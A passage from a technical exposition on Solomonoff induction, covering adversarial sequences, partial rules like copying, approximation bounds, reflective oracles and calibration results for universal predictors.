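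The advantage recurs at every power of ten, so programs that copy or reverse their guesses eventually gain almost all the weight. They output a 1 with probability 4/9 when they copy and 5/9 when they reverse. The approach's forecasts at powers of ten therefore keep switching between 4/9 and 5/9 instead of settling on 1/3.

M does not have this problem, because E is computable and M's forecasts converge to E's actual symbols. The even positions behave like one coin and the odd positions like another, so unstable frequencies do not cause the problem. A follow-up post, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: Iterated Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction*, suggests a possible fix: combining only probabilities calculated with equal resources, so that a forecast does not have to agree with an earlier guess made with less computation. The post does not prove that this works in general.

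### A game between a learner and an adversary

In the attacks above, only the adversary knows its opponent's program. Brand and Dowe study a game in which both sides are programs that can learn. In each round, the learner and the adversary both choose 0 or 1. The learner wins if the symbols match, and otherwise the adversary wins. Both see only the record of who won each earlier round.

If both programs must always give an answer, whoever chooses a program second has the advantage. If the adversary draws its program at random from a known distribution, some finite list contains that program with probability 99 per cent. The learner can store this list, copy the first program on it, and move to the next after each loss. If the adversary's program is on the list, the learner eventually reaches it and then wins every round. The adversary can use the same method against a learner that draws its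 program at random, emitting the opposite of what the current program on its list predicts. Because each side can almost always beat the other's fixed strategy, the game has no equilibrium.

The result changes if programs may run for ever, with an endless run counting as a 0. The learner can work through a list of all programs. After d losses, it runs program d and copies its behaviour, including running for ever. If the adversary uses program x, the learner loses at most x rounds. The adversary cannot use the opposite strategy, because it would have to output a 1 exactly when another program runs for ever, and no program can do this in general.

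M's class includes semimeasures for a related reason. A program can list all the programs if those that may stall are included, but it can't list only the ones that never stall. But searching a list is much less efficient than using a mixture. A program with a 20-bit description may be around the millionth on the list, so the learner could make about a million wrong guesses before finding it. M, which is a mixture, makes at most about 20 wrong guesses on a fixed sequence with a 20-bit description.

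Randomness helps the learner with some uncomputable sequences. Brand and Dowe study sequences for which a program can list all the positions of the 0s, but perhaps not those of the 1s. For any deterministic learner, they construct such a sequence on which the learner loses every round. A randomised learner can, with probability 1, reduce its share of losses to zero on every such sequence.

The learner does this by storing information in its own moves. Suppose it needs the next 1,023 symbols. For each position, it has a program that halts exactly when the symbol is 0. In one round it runs all these programs and halts only if at least 512 of them do. Its move records whether it halts, even if the computation runs forever. Ten such rounds give the exact number of 0s. The learner can then run the programs until that many have halted, and the remaining positions must all be 1s. To read its own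 moves from the record of wins and losses, it needs the opponent's symbols in those ten rounds. It starts by guessing a few at random and tries again if they are wrong.

### What a small approximation error can cost

Putnam's argument proves that every computable predictor fails on some source, but it doesn't show how much a good approximation loses on a particular one. Calling a predictor an approximation doesn't settle this. Sterkenburg notes that any computable predictor counts as a finite approximation of M for some choice of universal machine and limits. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) measure a predictor's distance from the ideal mixture by η, the expected extra log loss, in bits, on a source drawn at random according to the mixture's weights.

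If a source has weight w, they prove that the approximation's expected total squared error on it is at most about

1.1 × (log(1/w) + η/w).

The error here is the sum of the squared errors for both symbols, which is twice the squared error for the probability of a 1 alone. The ideal mixture's error is of order log(1/w), but the approximation can add an error of order η/w. For a source with weight w = 2^(−20) and η = 0.01, log(1/w) is 20 in base 2, while η/w is about 10,500.

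Li and Teng show that an excess of this order can occur. Suppose the mixture gives probability 2^(−20) to the beginning of a computable sequence. We replace the next 10,485 forecasts along the sequence with 1/2 and leave all other forecasts unchanged. Each replacement adds at most 1 bit of loss, and the mixture reaches it with probability at most 2^(−20), so the total expected loss is below 0.01 bits. On the sequence, however, every replaced forecast has a squared error of 1/2, for a total of about 5,240. Li and Teng prove that, for any positive η, infinitely many computable sources allow an excess of order η/w.

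The approximation's expected excess error is much smaller when averaged over all sources with the mixture's own weights. This average is at most 0.69η, or 0.007 in this example. The altered forecasts above add about 5,240 to the error, but only in about one case in a million.

The average guarantee weakens if sources occur with different frequencies from those in the mixture. Suppose no source is more than C times as likely as its weight implies. Li and Teng bound the average excess error by

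0.69 × (√(log C) + √(Cη))².

With C = 100 and η = 0.01, this is about 8.9. Changing the universal machine also changes the weights. If description lengths change by at most c bits, the bound is of order c + 4^c · η. For c = 10 and η = 0.01, the second term is about 10,500. The choice of machine can therefore matter much more for an approximation than for the ideal predictor, where it adds at most a fixed number of bits to the loss.

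Li and Teng apply these results to language models, because training to reduce log loss pushes a model towards the ideal mixture for its training tasks. They suggest the results help explain how models can do well on broad benchmarks but badly on rare tasks. If a family of tasks makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the bound on its average excess error is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ. Giving an important but rare family a larger share of the data therefore lowers this bound.

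Putnam's argument limits these bounds to sequences of fixed length. If a computable predictor had a finite η over an infinite sequence, its total error would be finite on every computable source, and Putnam's sequence rules this out. So η must grow without limit as the length n increases. But the required growth can be extremely slow. If Putnam's sequence has weight 2^(−1,050), the bound requires η to grow by only about 2^(−1,051) bits per symbol in the long run, which is negligible at any length anyone could observe.

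## Can it learn a rule that governs only part of an adversarial sequence?

Suppose an adversary freely chooses every odd-numbered symbol in a sequence, while every even-numbered symbol copies the one before, as in 00 11 11 00 11. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) remarked that any child would soon predict the copies perfectly, but he listed the question of whether Solomonoff's method would do so as unsolved.

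Classification problems have the same form. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives the example of a sequence that alternates images of characters with their labels. The rule that turns an image into a label may be simple even if no computable source produces the images.

### Why the earlier guarantees leave the question open

If a fair coin decides the odd symbols, a short program can calculate all the source's probabilities, so Solomonoff's theorem applies and M's forecasts for the copies approach 1 with probability 1. But if an adversary chooses the odd symbols by looking at M's forecasts, there may be no computable measure that describes the sequence, and the theorem no longer applies.

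The regret bound still applies, but it limits only M's total loss. A rival that forecasts 1/2 at odd positions and predicts that each even symbol copies the one before it loses 1 bit per pair. If the rival takes 50 bits to describe, M loses at most n + 50 bits on n pairs. But the adversary's symbols may contain patterns that M can exploit and the rival cannot. If M loses 1,000 fewer bits than the rival at odd positions, the bound allows it to lose up to 1,050 bits on the copies.

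A better rival for this purpose is a hybrid that uses M's forecasts at odd positions and copies at even ones. The hybrid has the same loss as M at odd positions and no loss at even ones, so a bound on M's regret against it would limit M's loss on the copies alone. However, dominance gives such a bound only against members of M's class, and the hybrid is not guaranteed to be one because M's forecasts are ratios that no program can approach from below.

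### Normalised M learns the rule

Lattimore and colleagues found a different proof, which works for normalised M. Their theorem covers every total computable rule, meaning a program that halts on every string and either predicts the next symbol or abstains. If such a rule makes infinitely many predictions along a sequence, all correct, then the probability normalised M assigns to the predicted symbols approaches 1. The other symbols in the sequence can be arbitrary.

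Let x be a history at which the rule makes a prediction, r the symbol it predicts, and w the wrong symbol. Normalised M gives w probability M(xw)/(M(xr) + M(xw)), which is at most M(xw)/M(xr). The proof shows that this ratio goes to zero.

The string xw obeys the rule until its last symbol and then breaks it. No string of this kind can be the beginning of another, because the longer one would have broken the rule too early. Their M-values therefore sum to at most 1. A program can recognise these strings, since the rule always gives an answer, and it can list rising underestimates of their M-values. By a standard theorem, any values with these two properties are at most a constant times 2^(−K). This makes M(xw) at most a constant times 2^(−K(xw)). Changing the last symbol of a string changes its complexity by at most a few bits, so

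M(xw)/M(xr) ≤ C · 2^(−K(xr))/M(xr),

where C depends on the rule but not on x.

The right-hand side goes to zero along every infinite sequence, roughly because a description of a string has to specify where the string ends, whereas M counts every program whose output begins with the string. For a run of n 0s, M stays above a fixed positive value as n grows, because one short program prints 0s forever. But 2^(−K) goes to zero, because a description of the run has to specify n.

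Lattimore and colleagues took the general fact from an unpublished proof by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of that proof, but the results in their paper *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) imply the same fact.

The theorem extends to some rules that fail to halt on certain strings, as long as they halt on every prefix of the actual sequence. For example, a sequence might consist of halting programs, each followed by the first symbol of its output. That symbol can be predicted by running the program, and normalised M learns to predict it too. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for rules that abstain by running forever, such as one that predicts a 1 if a given program halts and otherwise never answers.

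### How lost probability defeats M

Without normalisation, M can fail to learn even the copying rule. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence that obeys the rule, but M's probability for the copied symbol does not converge to 1.

The construction first finds a string whose two one-symbol extensions both have low probability under M. It fixes a number n, starts with the empty string, and runs a program that lists rising underestimates of M. Whenever these show that one of the two extensions has an M-value above 2^(−n), the construction appends the other symbol. Each step abandons more than 2^(−n) of M's probability, so there are fewer than 2^n steps. At the string z where the process stops, neither extension has an M-value above 2^(−n), so M(z0) + M(z1) is at most 2 · 2^(−n).

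M(z) itself is much larger. The program that builds z needs only the number n. It prints z and then searches forever for a condition that would make it print more. Describing n takes about 2 log n bits, so M(z) is at least of order 1/n². For n = 30, M's probability that any symbol follows z is therefore about 2 in a million, up to a constant factor.

Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into an infinite sequence, increasing n fast enough that the earlier strings do not spoil the effect of the later ones. On this sequence, M's probability that another symbol will appear comes arbitrarily close to zero. They then double every symbol, so the result obeys the copying rule. A fixed routine turns any program that stalls after a symbol of the original sequence into one that stalls between that symbol and its copy. Programs of this second kind therefore hold at least a fixed fraction of M's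 probability at infinitely many even positions, so the probability M gives the copy at those positions is at least a fixed amount below 1.

The missing probability belongs to programs that will never print anything again, and normalisation removes their share. The wrong symbol's probability approaches zero with or without normalisation. Even without normalisation, M's probability for the right copy stays above a fixed positive number, so M eventually guesses every copy correctly.

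Solomonoff's theorem holds for both M and normalised M, so Lattimore and colleagues were surprised to find a result that depends on which is used. The failure may also depend on which universal semimeasure is chosen as M, as Bauwens and Kuznetsov think it affects some but not others.

### How many errors come first?

On a computable sequence, the total probability that M assigns to wrong symbols is at most about 0.69 times the length of the sequence's description in bits. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether a similar bound holds for a rule that governs only some of the symbols, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that it does not. Even for the copying rule, the total probability that normalised M assigns to wrong copies can be infinite.

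M therefore also does not dominate the hybrid that uses normalised M's forecasts at odd positions and copying at even ones. If it did, normalised M's loss on the copies would be bounded, and so would this total.

The proof uses a game that shows why rising estimates cause trouble. Alice assigns strings weights totaling at most 1, and Bob builds a semimeasure B. Both may raise their numbers but never lower them. Alice wins if the ratios of her weights to Bob's values sum to more than 1 along some sequence.

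Alice first places weight 1/4 on each of the strings 0 and 00. To keep the two ratios from summing to more than 1, Bob has to make B(0) at least 1/2. If he makes B(0) larger than 1/2, Alice places her remaining 1/2 on the string 1, where Bob has less than 1/2 left. If he makes it exactly 1/2, B(00) must also be 1/2. Alice then places her remaining 1/2 on 01, where Bob can never have more than 1/2, so the ratios along 01 sum to at least 5/4.

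Bob would not have lost if he had known Alice's weights in advance. M is in Bob's position because its values come from estimates that only rise, and Alice's weights represent the probability of breaking the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov repeat a more elaborate version of this strategy on longer and longer strings, which makes the sum grow without limit.

The total error may grow very slowly. Their lower bound for the copying rule is of order log N/log log N, reached at infinitely many lengths N. That is about 4.6 for a million symbols and 7.5 for a trillion, before multiplying by an unknown constant. They also prove that the sum is always finite when each error is squared, or raised to any other fixed power above 1. But their bound grows exponentially with the length of the rule. For a 100-bit rule, the bound on the sum of squared errors is of order 10^68, and they do not know whether a much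 smaller bound holds.

Their bound for classification is far better. If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed time limit, the sum of squared errors on the labels is at most of order k³ log⁴ k. For a 100-bit program, this is about 2 billion times a constant that depends on the time limit.

The infinite total bears on the old question of whether the sun will always rise. After a long enough run of 0s, normalised M gives a probability close to 1 that the 0s will continue forever. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that if only the even symbols are all 0, then for some choice of the odd symbols, the product of all M's future forecasts of a 0 at even positions is zero, however long the record already is, even though the individual forecasts approach 1. Such choices have probability zero under every computable measure.

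If someone fixes in advance which symbols are inputs and which are labels, a different predictor avoids the problem by taking the inputs as given and assigning probabilities only to the labels. When a k-bit classifier determines the labels, Bauwens and Kuznetsov bound the predictor's total error on them by 0.69k plus a constant, whatever the inputs. This method does not suit a single predictor that has to learn many rules governing different, overlapping sets of symbols.

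### Reflective oracles

The hybrid argument would work for a universal predictor if the models in its class could compute its forecasts. An oracle is an imaginary device that gives a machine answers it could not compute. Machines with an oracle for the halting problem could calculate M's forecasts, but the best predictor for this larger class would again lie outside it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, attribute the difficulty to self-reference. A machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary machines, but in general it cannot predict other machines that consult the same oracle.

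They therefore introduced the reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given machine outputs a 1 with probability above a threshold p. For a machine that always halts, the oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Letting the oracle answer randomly removes the usual contradiction. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting a 1 is above 1/2, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output a 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output a 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where the definition permits random answers. *Limit-Computable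 Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) notes that every reflective oracle must answer this machine in this way.

In their version of the definition, the oracle also handles machines that may never produce an output. Suppose a machine outputs a 1 with probability 0.6, outputs a 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle behaves as if the probability of a 1 were a specific number between 0.6 and 0.7, and the probability of a 0 were the rest. The two probabilities then sum to 1, so every machine yields a proper probability measure. Another machine can find the number by repeated halving. It queries the oracle to test whether the number is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten queries locate the number to within 0.001.

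For a fixed reflective oracle, the measures that arise in this way form the reflective class, which contains every computable measure. Wyeth and colleagues show that it also contains a reflective predictor, R, that dominates the whole class. For every measure ν in the class, R gives any string at least 2^(−K(ν)) times the probability that ν gives it. Here K(ν) is the description length of a machine for ν that may use the oracle. R's forecasts always sum to one, and any machine with the oracle can calculate them to any precision.

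*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) had already used the same closure property in game theory, where it lets a Bayesian player give positive probability to equally powerful opponents who reason the same way.

Closure also changes the outcome when an adversary uses the oracle. Suppose a source uses the oracle to check whether R's forecast of a 1 is above 1/2, then emits 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. This source belongs to R's own class, so R's forecasts approach its probabilities with probability 1. Whenever R's forecast differs from 1/2, the source's probability of a 1 is either 0 or 1, and R's forecast is off by more than 1/2. This can happen only finitely often, so R's forecast must eventually be exactly 1/2 at every step, and from then on the oracle's random answers determine the source's symbols.

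An adversary outside the class can still make all of R's guesses wrong by always breaking ties against them. R's forecasts then approach 1/2, for the same reason that M's do under this attack.

### Altering the predictor's own forecasts

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses this closure to make the hybrid argument work. The hybrid now uses R's forecasts at odd positions and copies at even ones. A machine with the oracle can do this, so the hybrid belongs to the reflective class and R dominates it.

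If the hybrid has a weight of 2^(−100), R's total loss exceeds the hybrid's by at most 100 bits on every sequence. Their losses at odd positions are identical, so the difference comes entirely from even positions, where the hybrid loses nothing as long as the sequence obeys the rule. R therefore loses at most 100 bits on all the copies together.

This bound holds even if the adversary sees R's forecast before choosing each odd symbol. R predicts at most 100 copies incorrectly, and the total probability it assigns to wrong copies is at most 69.3. For normalised M, that total can be infinite.

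The weight depends mainly on the length of the rule, because the rest of the hybrid's description is an instruction to use R's forecasts everywhere else, which adds only a constant number of bits. The argument therefore works for any total computable rule, and for other computable ways of altering R's forecasts. Kusum also uses the same argument to prove that R is calibrated in a certain sense on every sequence.

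### Rules that restrict only a probability

The copying rule does not constrain the odd symbols, so many different probability measures satisfy it. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, represents such a partial hypothesis by the set of all measures compatible with it, and calls this set an incomplete model. The set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two measures in it is also in it.

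Incomplete models can also restrict probabilities without fixing any symbol. In one of Kosoy's examples, each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and each value always has a probability of at least 0.1. This model covers any process seen through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random value with probability 0.3. Several incomplete models can be true of the same source. For example, one may describe the noise while another describes a pattern at certain positions.

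Kosoy proved that for any countable collection of incomplete models that meets some technical conditions, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every true model in the collection. This holds even if an adversary chooses the source from those a true model allows and bases the choice on the forecasts. The forecaster works like a betting market. Each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets are profitable if the model is true and the prices violate it. The forecaster sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group never make a net profit, which limits what any one of them can win. If the prices kept violating a true model, one of its gamblers would win without limit, so the violations have to fade.

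Kosoy's theorem covers very general models and guarantees convergence, but it doesn't bound the number of violations. Kusum considers a narrower kind of model and obtains an explicit bound for R itself. After each history, a program calculates a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the probability that the next symbol is a 1. The incomplete model contains every measure whose probabilities always stay within these limits. Where the rule doesn't apply, the limits are 0 and 1.

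Let d be the distance from R's forecast to the permitted interval, so that d is zero if the forecast lies inside it. For every source in the model,

expected sum of d² over all steps ≤ (ln 2/2) · (K(l, u) + C) ≈ 0.35 · (K(l, u) + C).

Here K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program that calculates both limits, and C is a constant that does not depend on the model or the source. Because the expected sum is finite, d goes to zero with probability 1.

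The proof compares R with a hybrid that moves each of R's forecasts to the nearest value in the permitted interval. If the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8, the hybrid changes a forecast of 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves a forecast of 0.7 unchanged. The hybrid belongs to the reflective class, so R's total log loss never exceeds the hybrid's by more than K(l, u) + C bits.

Moving a forecast to the interval also lowers the expected loss, wherever in the interval the true probability lies. In the example, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 saves an average of 0.088 bits if the true probability is 0.7, and 0.029 bits if it is 0.6, the least favourable case. In general, a move of distance d saves at least 2.885d² bits on average, which follows from Pinsker's inequality, as in the proof of Solomonoff's theorem. The total saving is limited, which also limits the violations.

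Suppose that the constraint's description and the constant C total 100 bits. Each violation of more than 0.1 gives the hybrid an expected saving of at least 0.02885 bits, so the expected number of such violations over the whole infinite sequence is at most 100/0.02885, or about 3,466. For violations of more than 0.01, the limit is about 347,000.

Solomonoff's theorem gives the same limits for M on a computable source with a 100-bit description. Here the 100 bits describe only the constraint, rather than every probability of the source as in that theorem, so the rest of the source can be arbitrarily complex.

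For example, suppose that the symbol at each even position copies its predecessor with probability 0.9 and differs otherwise. The adversary can fill the odd positions with ever longer runs of 0s and 1s that end at uncomputable times, so that the share of 1s never converges. At even positions, the probability R gives to a 1 still approaches 0.9 after a 1 and 0.1 after a 0.

Forecasts that satisfy a constraint may still be poor. In the earlier example, the source's probabilities are 1/4 or 3/4 according to a random sequence. If the constraint is only that the probability lies between 1/4 and 3/4, a forecaster who always says 1/2 satisfies it but loses 0.189 bits per symbol more than one who knows the random sequence.

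Kusum extends the theorem to constraints on the next m symbols, such as a minimum probability that at least one of the next ten is a 1. The bound grows slightly faster than m. For ten symbols and the same 100 bits, the expected number of violations larger than 0.1 is at most about 36,000.

### What remains unsettled

Lattimore and colleagues asked in 2011 whether normalised M can also learn rules that give only the probability of a symbol, such as the noisy copying rule. Kusum's theorem settles this for R, because a fixed probability is an interval whose two limits are equal. It does not settle it for normalised M.

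| Predictor | Rule that determines the symbol | Rule that gives only its probability |
|---|---|---|
| M | forecasts may not converge | forecasts may not converge |
| Normalised M | forecasts converge, but the total error can be infinite | open |
| Reflective predictor | forecasts converge, with a finite total error | forecasts converge, with a finite expected sum of squared errors |

The 2011 proof does not extend easily to probabilistic rules. It relies on strings that break the rule at their last symbol, but under the noisy copying rule either symbol may follow any history, so no single symbol can break the rule. Kusum's argument does not extend to normalised M, because it works only if the predictor dominates hybrids built from its own forecasts, and normalised M does not dominate them even for the copying rule.

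### What the oracle costs

No program can act as a reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such oracles exist, but their proof does not construct one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to each of the oracle's answer probabilities, though in general nobody can tell how close the current guess is. With a limit-computable oracle, R's forecasts are limit-computable too. M's forecasts are also limit-computable but not computable, so by this measure R is no harder to compute than M.

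Only the predictor needs the oracle. The interval theorem's only condition on the source is that the limits be computable without one.

The oracle is unnecessary for some problems. Normalised M eventually learns every deterministic rule without it, and if the inputs and labels are fixed in advance, the predictor that takes the inputs as given has a bound as good as R's. The oracle helps most when the rules are probabilistic, or when a single predictor has to satisfy many overlapping rules without knowing in advance where each applies.

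The choice of oracle is a more serious difficulty, because many reflective oracles exist. If a machine never halts, all its probability is lost, and the definition allows an oracle to replace the lost probability with any measure. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that for every measure, some reflective oracle puts it in the reflective class. With a suitable oracle, R could therefore predict even a sequence that defeats M completely. No single oracle can do this for every sequence, because there are only countably many machines.

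Changing the universal machine changes M's bounds by a constant, but changing the oracle can change whether a source belongs to the class. Any claim that R can predict a particular uncomputable source therefore depends on which oracle R uses. But Kusum's bounds for computable constraints hold for every reflective oracle, although the constant C may differ.

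## What should forecasts match when frequencies never settle?

Suppose we replace each symbol in the doubling blocks with a coin flip that gives 1 with probability 1/4 in the blocks that were all 0s and 3/4 in the blocks that were all 1s. On almost every run, the running share of 1s swings between 5/12 and 7/12 forever, so no single number matches it. M can still do well because its forecasts approach the true probabilities, as they did on the noisy blocks with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Among the occasions when M's forecast is close to 3/4, the share of 1s approaches 3/4, and the same holds for 1/4.

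M is therefore calibrated on a source whose overall frequency never settles. Its average forecast swings between 5/12 and 7/12 along with the share of 1s, and the difference between the average forecast and that share goes to zero. A forecaster that gives 1/2 at every step is not calibrated on this source, because the share of 1s in the whole sequence does not converge to 1/2.

### Sequences that defeat every deterministic forecaster

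Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that Bayesian forecasters assign probability 1 to their own calibration. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, each difference between a symbol and its forecast has an expected value of zero given the past, so the differences tend to cancel. Over 10,000 forecasts, the standard deviation of the average difference is then at most 0.005.

But the forecaster assigns that probability of 1, and it may assign probability zero to the actual sequence. Laplace's rule assumes a coin of unknown bias, so it assigns probability 1 to its own calibration, yet it is miscalibrated on the plain doubling blocks. David Oakes and Dawid showed in 1985 that every deterministic method is miscalibrated on some sequence, as *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) recounts. The adversary who makes every guess wrong also makes the forecasts miscalibrated,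 because a 1 follows every forecast below 1/2 and a 0 follows every forecast above 1/2. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) extends constructions of this kind to forecasters whose forecasts do not come from any overall probability distribution. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) argues that such failures are typical in a topological sense.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra avoided the problem in 1998 by letting the forecaster randomise. The adversary may know the method and the whole past, but must choose the next symbol before the forecaster draws a forecast at random.

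A later method of Foster's restricts forecasts to a grid, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. For each forecast on the grid, the forecaster records whether 1s have followed it too often or too rarely. They can never follow a forecast of 0 too rarely or a forecast of 1 too often. So the grid must contain either a forecast with an accurate record or two neighbours where 1s have followed the lower one too often and the upper one too rarely. The forecaster uses a forecast with an accurate record if there is one, and otherwise draws one of the two neighbours at random.

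*Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) removes the random draw. The forecaster announces both neighbouring forecasts, and the next symbol counts only towards the better of the two. A 1 counts towards the upper forecast, whose record had too few 1s, and a 0 counts towards the lower one, whose record had too many. Either symbol moves a record in the right direction, so the adversary gains nothing by seeing both forecasts in advance.

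*Approachability, Regret and Calibration* points out that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass the same calibration test as an expert who knows the true process. Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. But the same result means that a forecaster can match the long-run behaviour of any sequence without a correct model of it.

### Tests without sharp boundaries

The adversary against deterministic forecasters relies on a sharp boundary at 1/2. When the forecaster is normalised M, its forecasts approach 1/2, but a 1 follows every forecast just below 1/2 and a 0 follows every forecast just above it. The calibration error is therefore about 1/2 in each group if we test the two separately. Pooling all forecasts between 0.49 and 0.51 removes the error, because the share of 1s among them also approaches 1/2.

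Sham Kakade and Foster therefore proposed a weaker form of calibration in 2004. It weights each occasion by a continuous function of the forecast, so nearly equal forecasts get nearly equal weights. Deterministic forecasters can meet this standard on every sequence.

Defensive forecasting, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, shows why continuity helps. Before each symbol, a sceptic names a stake S(p) for every forecast p that the forecaster might announce. The sceptic's gain is S(p) · (x − p), where x is the next symbol, so a positive stake is a bet on 1 and a negative stake is a bet on 0. If S is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent a gain:

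- If S(p) is zero for some p, the forecaster announces that p, and no money changes hands.
- If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 1, and the sceptic cannot win.
- If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0, and again the sceptic cannot win.

With a sharp boundary, the stake can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero, which may leave the forecaster with no safe choice. If the stakes are continuous, the forecaster can test for many kinds of miscalibration at once by adding up the stakes of many sceptics.

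### How far can M's forecasts drift from the count of 1s?

Foster's and Vovk's forecasters choose each forecast to pass a calibration test. M forecasts by weighing programs, so it is less obvious that its forecasts pass one.

On a computable source, M's forecasts add up to roughly the number of 1s, even if the frequency of 1s never settles. Suppose the source has a 100-bit description. By Solomonoff's theorem, the absolute differences between M's forecasts and the true probabilities over a million symbols have an expected sum of at most about 5,900. The difference between the number of 1s and the sum of the true probabilities has a standard deviation of at most about 500. The sum of M's forecasts is therefore usually within 10,000 (1 per cent of the sequence length) of the number of 1s.

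In March 2023 Ebtekar asked how much the number of 1s in the first n symbols of an arbitrary sequence can differ from the sum of M's forecasts of a 1. The difference stays small on the always-wrong sequence. Each forecast is only slightly more than 1/2 away from the symbol, and the errors in the two directions nearly cancel because the share of 1s is close to 1/2. The earlier limits on that share imply that the difference for normalised M is at most about 3,300 over a million symbols.

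Ebtekar also ruled out a large difference between M's forecasts and f, the share of 1s, when the forecasts converge. M's total loss over n symbols cannot be much more than n·H(f), the loss of a forecaster who knows f in advance. A forecaster who settled on any other number would lose a fixed amount more per symbol, so M's forecasts can differ greatly from f only if they keep fluctuating.

Ebtekar thought M's forecasts might fail to match the frequency of 1s if they were close to 0 before every 0 and close to f before every 1, where f is the fraction of 1s among n symbols. The forecasts would then add up to about n·f², while the number of 1s is n·f. If half of a million symbols are 1s, the forecasts add up to about 250,000 and the true count is 500,000. M would lose about 1 bit on each 1 and almost nothing on each 0, for a total of about 500,000 bits. This is half of what a fair-coin forecaster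 loses, so comparing M with coins of fixed bias does not exclude this pattern.

Ebtekar noticed a problem with such forecasts: a value well above 0 would always mean that a 1 comes next. No program can calculate M's forecasts, but a program can keep improving its estimate of them for a very long time, then guess 1 if the estimate has risen well above 0. If this worked, M would give the program positive weight and would soon forecast the 1s with probability close to 1, contradicting the supposed pattern. The estimates would therefore have to stay misleadingly low before most of the 1s, for longer than any computable waiting time. Ebtekar asked whether this can happen, and the discussion ended without an answer.

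The question also has two versions, one for M with normalisation and one for M without it, because M without normalisation can lose probability to programs that stall. Ebtekar expected this loss to be too small to matter over a long sequence, but did not prove it. Kusum, with Ebtekar as one of the mentors, has since answered the question for the reflective predictor R, but it appears to be still open for M.

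### R is calibrated on every sequence

R dominates every measure that a machine can build from R's own forecasts, and Kusum uses this to derive calibration.

Let p be R's forecast of a 1 at some step, and let w(p) be a weight between 0 and 1. A program must be able to calculate the weight from approximations to p, which forces it to be continuous. Let W be the total weight after n symbols. Kusum proves that if W grows without limit, then

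(1/W) · sum of w(p) · (x − p) → 0,

where x is the symbol that follows each forecast. The result holds for every infinite sequence, with no exceptions and no assumption about the source.

The proof turns a lasting error into a profitable change to the forecasts. Choose a small number y, and multiply R's probability for each possible symbol x by

1 + y · w(p) · (x − p).

The new probabilities still sum to 1. If p is 0.6, the weight is 1 and y is 0.1, for instance, the probability of a 1 rises to 0.624 and the probability of a 0 falls to 0.376. The altered forecasts define a measure in the reflective class, so R's total loss can exceed the altered predictor's by only a constant amount. In natural logarithms,

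sum of ln(1 + y · w(p) · (x − p)) ≤ A,

where A is 0.693 times the length in bits of the description of the change, including a constant for R.

Let S be the sum of the weighted errors w(p) · (x − p). The logarithm of 1 + v is at least v − v² when v is between −1/2 and 1/2, and each squared term here is at most y² · w(p). It follows that y · S ≤ A + y² · W. For positive y, dividing by y · W gives

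S/W ≤ A/(y · W) + y.

The first term on the right vanishes as W grows, so in the long run S/W cannot stay above y. Using −y instead gives the same bound for errors in the other direction. Since y can be as small as we like, S/W goes to zero.

The inequality also gives a rate at which the average error shrinks. If describing the change takes 100 bits, the average error is below 0.017 once the total weight reaches a million, and below 0.0017 once it reaches 100 million.

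Setting every weight to 1 answers Ebtekar's question for R. With the same 100 bits, the sum of R's forecasts differs from the number of 1s by at most about 17,000 in a million symbols, for any sequence. The pattern Ebtekar feared would produce a difference of 250,000. For n symbols, the bound grows only slightly faster than √n. It can't be much smaller, because even on fair coin tosses, where the best forecast is always 1/2, the number of 1s typically differs from n/2 by about ½√n.

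For calibration, the weights pick out a range of forecasts. For example, the weight might be 1 for forecasts between 0.71 and 0.79 and fall steadily to 0 at 0.7 and 0.8. If R's forecasts keep returning to this range, the weighted share of 1s and the weighted average forecast approach each other, so in the long run both lie between 0.7 and 0.8.

The share of 1s and the average forecast need not converge. Suppose the source's probability of a 1 alternates between 0.72 and 0.78 in blocks that double in length. All of R's forecasts eventually fall in the range with full weight. The share of 1s and the average forecast both swing between 0.74 and 0.76 forever, but the difference between them goes to zero. If either converged, the other would converge to the same number.

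The proof also covers weights that a program computes from both the history and the forecast. For example, the program might count only the forecasts in alternate blocks. R passes any such test as long as the weights vary continuously with the forecast and their total grows without limit.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues had proved related results for logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Their general theorem guarantees only that the average error keeps returning to zero. To prove that it converges to zero, they add a condition on when the answers arrive. R sees each symbol before making its next forecast, so its average error converges.

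Like the hybrid argument for partial rules, this proof does not carry over to M.

### Replacing a single probability with a range

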